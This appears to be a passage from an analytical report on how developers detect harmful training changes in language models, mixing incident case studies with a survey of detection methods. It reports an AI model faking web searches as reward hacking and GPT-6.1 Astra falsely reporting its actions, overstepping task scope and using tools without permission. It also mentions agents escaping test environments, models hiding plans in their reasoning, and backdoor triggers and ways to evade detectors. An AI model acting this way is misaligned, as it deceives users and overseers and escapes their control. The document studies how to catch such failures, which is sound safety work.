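OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

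The creature words came from a reward for playful, nerdy answers. OpenAI had used it to train its models to adopt Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the data sets it examined, the reward tended to score the answers with those words higher.

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, even though OpenAI applied the reward only in samples with the prompt. The examples used for later fine-tuning then included the models' own answers, including some that mentioned goblins.

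OpenAI contrasts this habit with bugs that cause a failed evaluation or a spike in a training metric, but does not list the metrics it watched. If it tracked response length and entropy, as is common in reinforcement learning, neither gave a clear warning.

Arithmetic also suggests that tracking length would not have helped detect the problem. If one answer in ten had contained a goblin metaphor that added five tokens, which is surely far more than the true rate, the mean would have risen by half a token, or a seventh of the standard error with 10,000 answers per checkpoint. A goblin metaphor does not affect whether an answer is a refusal. The effect on entropy would have been similarly small, although the general overfamiliarity that users noticed might have changed length or entropy on its own.

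Counting words works much better. Suppose "goblin" appeared in 4 of every 100,000 responses before the launch and in 11 afterwards, a rise of 175%. In a million responses from each model, that is 40 against 110, a difference of more than five standard errors. This would remain significant after correcting for tests of 50,000 different words, so a developer would not need to suspect "goblin" in advance. The developer would still have to distinguish tics from ordinary changes in what people ask about. OpenAI found that "raccoon" and "pigeon" were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

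The case also shows a weakness in comparing each checkpoint only with the one before. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.4 already had the habit, so comparing the two would have understated how far it had grown since before GPT-5.1. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, employees noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

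### Searches that were really sums

GPT-5.1 had a more serious but much rarer fault. The model sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The fault would have been nearly undetectable in an average. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) reports it in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses in real ChatGPT conversations with a later model, GPT-5.4. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 responses would contain three or four cases. If each case added 200 tokens, the mean length would rise by 0.07 tokens, about 2% of a standard error. The rate in GPT-5.1 may have been higher, but it would have to be many times higher for the change in length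 to be detectable. A pretended search also isn't a refusal, because the model still answers the question.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a better test could have found the fault before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. They then used an automated audit to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in the responses. When they applied this method to GPT-5.1 in hindsight, they found calculator hacking. They regard this as limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

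In the same study, the simulation used realistic prompts but predicted only 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, about one twenty-first of the true rate. The study attributes the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the real service. At the predicted rate, 84% of samples of 10,000 responses would contain no cases. A developer who computes canary statistics in a similar test environment could therefore miss a fault that users encounter every day.

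Alarms based on live conversations have a different weakness, which is that misbehaviour rates vary even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across successive models. In the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did between models. Changes to the system prompt may account for some of that variation. An alarm threshold wide enough to allow for it would hide many real differences between models.

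OpenAI now tests directly for calculator hacking, mainly to check for regressions. Its evaluation of GPT-5.4 Thinking measures how often the model uses the calculator to avoid citing sources.

### A training error with no visible effect

Developers sometimes discover a training error but cannot find how it affected the model. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI tries not to grade this reasoning during reinforcement learning, because a model that loses reward for revealing a bad plan might learn to hide the plan and keep following it.

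In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded the reasoning of some released models, though not GPT-5.5. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reached a similar conclusion. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have raised about deploying the models.

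Canary statistics could not settle the remaining doubt. A developer would expect flat statistics if the error had done nothing, but they would also fit a model that had learned to replace one sentence of its reasoning with a harmless one.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI caught the most serious of these later problems before release. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do.

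Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used external tools or services without asking, even when this could be unsafe. But it had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete.

OpenAI has published no length, refusal or entropy figures for this comparison either. The improvement gives some reason to expect higher total output per task, because a model that finishes more of its work usually writes more and makes more tool calls. A developer would have welcomed that increase, but some of the extra output may have come from actions the user had not authorised, and the token count would not distinguish those from useful work.

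A false report can leave output length and token entropy unchanged, because "I fixed the bug and ran all the tests" is the same sentence whether or not the model ran them.

The refusal rate would fall as the model stopped asking for permission, but only if the developer counted such requests as refusals.

Such a fall in confirmation requests could easily have looked like progress, because OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking treat unnecessary requests as a fault, one that GPT-5.1 Thinking had shown. Fewer requests are good if the user has already given permission and bad otherwise. To tell which has happened, a developer has to compare what the model did with what it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance staying within scope with pushing through obstacles.

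Tests of scope and honesty make that comparison directly, and they helped stop a launch seventeen months after the sycophancy update. OpenAI held back the model because its behaviour had become worse, even though it was better at complex tasks.

Other pressures may have contributed to that decision. OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of test environments and into outside systems, and the company had paused some work on its most capable models. OpenAI has not published the size of the regression, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests detected a subtle change or an obvious one.

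The cause is still unknown. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will investigate it, keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. That plan suggests OpenAI believes further training can fix the problem without a new base model.

### The incidents compared

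OpenAI did not publish output length, refusal rate or token entropy for these incidents, so no cell in this table is marked "measured". "Inferred" means that the nature of the fault, or other published evidence, supports an estimate, and "unknown" means that the evidence does not support one.

| Incident | Output length | Refusal rate | Token entropy | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy update | Unknown; a small rise is plausible | Inferred: no large fall on openly harmful requests | Unknown | Users after launch; some testers had doubts before it |
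| Goblin metaphors, from GPT-5.1 | Inferred: negligible change from the metaphors | Inferred: no change | Inferred: negligible change from the metaphors | Users, staff and word counts |
| Calculator hacking, from GPT-5.1 | Inferred: negligible change | Inferred: no change | Inferred: negligible change | OpenAI's research; an audit found it again in hindsight |
| Accidental grading of reasoning | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently no visible change in behaviour |
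| GPT-6.1 Astra | Inferred: probably more output per task | Unknown; depends on whether requests for permission count | Unknown | Internal tests of scope and honesty, before launch |

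## Detection studies: what more sensitive tests find

A training change can leave output length, refusal rate and token entropy unchanged and still be easy to detect, because these three statistics capture very little of the information in a model's outputs. When "yes" and "no" swapped probabilities in the earlier example, entropy did not change, but the natural logarithm of each word's probability moved by 2.2. Anyone comparing the two checkpoints token by token would have seen that difference immediately.

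### Log-probability tracking

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) built a test that compares log probabilities, for customers who use a model through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to it) and can't see whether the provider has changed the model. A developer can use the same test to compare two checkpoints.

The test sends the model a single letter, "x", and requests one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. APIs that offer this feature list between 5 and 20 tokens. The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because the provider processes each request in a batch with others and may send it to different hardware. The test therefore repeats the request $N$ times for each version of the model, usually ten, and then takes these steps:

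1. For each token $i$, average its log-probability over the $N$ replies from the first version and over the $N$ replies from the second. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest log-probability listed there.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two averages, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, and average it over all $m$ tokens that appeared:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

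3. Pool the $2N$ replies, split them at random into two groups of $N$, and compute $S$ again. Repeat this many times.
4. Count the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

If the model hasn't changed, the real split is no different from a random one, so its $S$ should be similar to the values from random splits. Researchers usually conclude that the model has changed if the p-value is below 0.05.

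Chauvin and colleagues compared tests by their AUC (also called AUROC), the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen changed case a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of changes a test catches depends on the threshold a developer chooses, so the AUC alone doesn't give the detection rate.

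TinyChange, the benchmark created for the comparison, contains 290 altered models, 58 for each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each was made by fine-tuning the original model, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The smallest fine-tuning change was one training step on one example. All the fine-tuning examples were ordinary conversations with GPT-4.

| Test | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
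|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of the first token after "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Small knowledge test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Sampled text | The wording of 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the knowledge test overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate overall. Its advantage was clearer for small changes. In the tests that deleted weights, log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights were deleted, compared with about 6% for the knowledge test and 50% for the comparison of sampled text.

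All three tests had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues used the same very low learning rate for both kinds of training, so their LoRA changes may have been smaller than those in a typical LoRA run.

TinyChange contains none of the five failures considered here, so its results don't show that log-probability tracking would catch them. There is still good reason to expect tracking to detect many of them. Fine-tuning usually adjusts weights throughout a model, so training in a backdoor should slightly alter the reply to "x" even though "x" is not the trigger. Ten requests per version could therefore be enough to detect a backdoor that might take over a billion answers to detect from mean output length.

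Tests that check only the first token can miss changes that only affect later tokens. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that makes its model stop writing sooner. The first token could stay the same, so output length would be the better test.

### Monitoring live models

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They reported a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

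No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. When the researchers asked about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One suspected change was probably trivial. The tokens in the replies changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests the provider had altered only the software that converts between tokens and text.

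Log-probability tracking is also of limited use to outsiders, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to LLM APIs, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin and colleagues, describes a test that needs only the output tokens. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first token. With the sampling temperature near zero, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it gives sometimes one tied token and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model always gives the same token.

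The test finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one first token. Chauvin and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 requests to do this on most of the commercial services they tried. They report accuracy on TinyChange comparable to that of log-probability tracking, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest test that uses only text output. So even a developer limited to sampled text can detect small changes if the prompts are well chosen.

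### What a change alarm means

A detected change may be harmful or harmless, and Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. For each of 100 prompts, their test collects one response from the model being examined and 100 from a trusted copy of the original. It scores each response by how highly the original model ranks its tokens, then finds where the examined model's score falls among the other 100. If the two models are identical, every position is equally likely, so the positions across the 100 prompts should be spread evenly. An uneven spread means the models differ.

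The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful answers. They used LoRA with a learning rate 100 times that of TinyChange. The test detected both kinds of training within the first pass through the data (about 16 steps), so LoRA training isn't always hard to detect.

Zhu and colleagues also tried entropy as the score, but it separated models less well than the ranks did. This is only indirect evidence about token entropy as a canary statistic, because they measured the original model's uncertainty about each response, not that of the model that wrote it.

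The results of the detection studies illustrate the central limit of change detection. Every training step changes the model, so a sufficiently sensitive test flags every update, whether or not it is corrupt. Developers therefore can't use such a test to identify the corrupt updates.

Measuring how much an update changes a model helps only if corrupt updates tend to be larger than ordinary ones. Lamerton and Roger's experiment gives a reason to doubt this, since the model that differed most from the original showed the secret loyalty least often. If 1% of the training examples are harmful, the other 99% may cause most of the change.

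Sensitive tests can also detect differences that have nothing to do with training. Zhu and colleagues tested commercial providers with a method that compares the characters in sampled text. It flagged one provider in every trial. That provider had been leaving out the space at the start of each response, and after the researchers restored the space, the method flagged it in about a fifth of trials.

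A change alarm is most useful when a model's behaviour should not have changed. Chauvin and colleagues recount that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's responses in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had not meant to change the model's behaviour, so an alarm would have been a reason to investigate. An alarm is less useful after a planned training run, because the developer already knows that the model has changed and needs to know how.

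### Looking at internal activity

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, describes an auditor meant to react only to harmful changes. Despite its name, it uses none of the canary statistics. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10 to 30 prompts and subtracts the original's internal activity at one layer from the fine-tuned model's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then breaks the difference into features. The auditor discards features that mainly reflect style, such as punctuation and formatting, and measures the size of what remains:

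$$S(x) = \left\|\widehat{\Delta h}(x)\right\|^2$$

Here $\widehat{\Delta h}(x)$ is the filtered difference for prompt $x$. The auditor flags a model if its average score is well above the scores of harmless fine-tunes.

In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, of which between 1% and 20% was harmful. The auditor's AUC was 1.000 at every level. For comparison, Parekh used amplified generation, which exaggerates the difference between the two models' predictions so that rare behaviour appears more often in the text. This method gave no signal until 7.5% of the training examples were harmful.

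That comparison doesn't show how length, refusal rate or entropy would have performed, because Parekh measured none of them. It is also weak evidence that the harm was invisible in the text. Parekh tested amplified generation on 30 prompts and counted it as a detection only if more than 5% of the answers were harmful, which meant at least two answers. If the true rate were 5%, that test would miss it more than half the time.

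Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem can't be detected from text when less than 7.5% of the training data is harmful. Parekh tried to repair a model trained on data that was only 5% harmful by suppressing some of its features, which cut the share of harmful answers from 70% to 10%. The prompts in the repair experiment may have been more provocative than the ones in the detection test, but if so, better prompts would have exposed the problem in the text.

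The perfect score at 1% also needs independent confirmation. The reported gap between contaminated and clean scores was 3.28 standard deviations, which implies an AUC of about 0.99 if the scores follow a normal curve, so a small sample could easily give 1.000. More puzzlingly, the gap was only slightly larger, at 3.67, when 20% of the data was harmful. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share of harmful data. With the values given for this model, the formula implies an AUC of only about 0.62 at 1%. Some other difference between the contaminated and clean runs may have contributed to the perfect score.

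Results on other models were weaker. With 5% harmful data, three of the four models reached an AUC of at least 0.95, but the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 reached only about 0.82. The Qwen model's AUC also fell, to between 0.82 and 0.86, when Parekh trained it with a small LoRA. None of the models had more than about 2 billion parameters.

The most promising result is that the auditor did not react to all fine-tuning. In two controls, one fine-tuned on a harmless legal persona and the other on random tokens, the AUC was about 0.5. If that holds for larger models and other harmless updates, the auditor would avoid the main limitation of change detection, which is that it also flags harmless changes. But it might miss an unwanted change of persona that doesn't resemble harmful advice.

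A simpler measure, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, may work nearly as well. On a separate task, identifying harmful prompts, it matched the auditor's AUC of 0.96. Parekh argues that the features are still more useful because a developer can inspect or suppress them, whereas KL divergence gives only a number.

### Reading the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights themselves. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and use singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, to find the directions in which training changed each matrix most:

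$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The largest values of $\sigma_i$ mark the most important directions, and the vectors $u_i$ show how each one affects the model's internal activity. The monitor tracks the top 20 directions in each of two matrices per layer. It records how strongly the model's activity aligns with each direction during ordinary conversations, then flags any later input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range.

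The monitor, tested on nine types of backdoored model, caught between 56% and 100% of triggered responses and wrongly flagged at most about 1% of ordinary ones. It generally did better on models trained with LoRA, where log-probability tracking did worse, probably because LoRA confines the weight change to a few directions, so 20 directions per matrix cover most of it.

One of the nine types resembles a reward error on rare inputs. Its models were subjected to Rando and Tramèr's preference-poisoning attack, and the monitor caught 99.8% of their triggered responses.

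False alarms become rarer as the recorded ranges widen. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate after about $n$ ordinary inputs is at most roughly $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% takes about 256,000 inputs. However, the monitor also widens its ranges after an alarm, so if the developer ignores the first triggered response, the monitor may miss the next one.

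*Watch the Weights* also suggests a way to find out what a model learned from an update. Zhong and Raghunathan collected the conversations that produced the most extreme alignments in three popular open models. The conversations collected for OLMo included many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of OLMo's collected conversations but only 0.1% of its fine-tuning data, and the researchers traced the pattern to one part of that data. This method gives a developer conversations to read, which a change alarm does not. However, it reveals only behaviour that appears in those conversations, so a backdoor remains hidden until somebody uses its trigger.

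The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* also needs a triggered input, but it does not rely on internal activity, which an attacker can disguise. It makes many small random changes to the weights and records how well each altered model predicts the original model's outputs. Across the altered models, prediction quality on ordinary inputs correlates with prediction quality on a set of trusted examples. This correlation is weaker for triggered inputs because the backdoor depends on the weights differently.

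### Finding a trigger without using it

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* studies models that agree with a user's wrong suggestion only when a trigger is present. It recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model.

The idea is that a model trained to respond to a particular token must have changed the weights that process that token. For each token $k$, the method takes the original model's internal representation of it, $x(k)$, multiplies it by the change in the weights, and measures the size of the result:

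$$\sigma(k) = \left\|\Delta W\,x(k)\right\|$$

These raw scores are not much use, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated harmless fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across pairs of harmless fine-tunes:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

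It repeats this in several early layers and reports the highest-scoring word-like token. For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which covered two model families and used trigger phrases chosen after the scoring method was fixed.

Like Parekh's auditor, this method compares a model with harmless fine-tunes, which control for the general effects of training. It needs at least six of them, and they can be trained on different tasks from the suspect model but must be comparable in other ways. When the same scores were used only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, two of six harmless models caused false alarms because they had been trained with a lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and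 every backdoor in that test was still detected.

The method has not been shown to work on large models or rare triggers. The main test used models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of their training examples. The AUC of a different weight-based detector, cited in the paper, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. An attacker who knows how the method works can also evade it without weakening the backdoor. An accidental corruption involves no attacker, but it may depend on a topic or a language instead of a particular token, in which case the method would have no trigger token to identify.

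### Targeted evaluations

A targeted evaluation measures one unwanted behaviour directly, so a developer who sees the score rise knows what has gone wrong. It requires no access to the weights. Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise of five percentage points in sycophantic answers, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the true share of sycophantic answers goes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the number of prompts needed for each checkpoint is about

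$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

This assumes that the judge, usually another language model, classifies every answer correctly. If it mislabels 10% of sycophantic answers and 10% of the others, a true rise of five points looks like a rise of four, and the random variation is larger.

| Sycophantic answers, before and after | Prompts with a perfect judge | Prompts with a judge that is 90% accurate |
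|---|---|---|
| 2% to 7% | 270 | 1,150 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 1,570 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,370 | 2,260 |

A test needs fewer prompts if both checkpoints get the same ones. In the second row, if 8% of prompts start producing a sycophantic answer and 3% stop, a test with a perfect judge needs about 340 prompts instead of 680. EMERGE has about 400 prompts per behaviour, so it is large enough to detect a rise of this size in favourable cases.

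Generating answers to 680 prompts from both checkpoints would cost about $7 at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, assuming 100 tokens per prompt and 400 per answer. Judging the answers with a model of similar price would add about $3. That is about 30,000 times the cost of one log-probability test, but still a very small expense for a company that trains large models.

Writing good prompts takes more effort because each one needs a known flaw or a correct answer, without which the judge may miss the sycophancy. People also need to check the judge's verdicts, since an inaccurate judge can double the number of prompts required. A developer may need a matched benign control to interpret a small rise in sycophancy.

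Generating answers is cheap enough that a developer can test for many behaviours. Testing for 20 of them while keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% takes about 1.9 times as many prompts per behaviour as testing for one, which would bring the total to around $400. OpenAI could easily have afforded a sycophancy evaluation before its April 2025 update.

A larger set of evaluations still covers only the behaviours someone thought to include, and it may miss some forms of those behaviours, as Baez and colleagues showed with two kinds of sycophancy.

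The conditions under which a model is tested matter as much as the behaviour being tested. Without the trigger, the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor would look no more sycophantic than a healthy model, even on an excellent sycophancy evaluation, however many prompts the developer used. But if the developer first recovered "ledger" from the weights and then tried likely phrases containing it, a handful of prompts might expose the backdoor.

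The table compares the methods by what they require and which of the five failures they have caught. Detecting a change without identifying the failure does not count as catching it.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Failures caught in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one output token | $0.14 a year for hourly requests | None tested; detects ordinary fine-tuning |
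| Border inputs | Output tokens only | Usually under 1,500 requests to set up | None tested; detects small changes of many kinds |
| Rank-based test | Output text and a trusted copy of the original | 100 responses from the tested model and 10,000 from the original | None identified; detects harmful and harmless training alike |
| CANARY auditor | Internal activity of both models | Training an autoencoder and harmless reference models | None of the five directly; detects training on harmful medical advice |
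| Monitoring directions of weight change | Both sets of weights and live inputs | A small calculation for every token | Backdoors, including some from poisoned rewards, once the trigger appears |
| Functional attribution | Weights, trusted examples and live inputs | Many slightly altered copies of the model | Backdoors, once the trigger appears |
| Reading triggers from weights | Both sets of weights | At least six harmless fine-tunes | Backdoors, including triggered sycophancy, in small models |
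| Targeted evaluation | Output text | About $10 per behaviour, plus writing and checking | All five, when researchers knew which behaviour and conditions to test |
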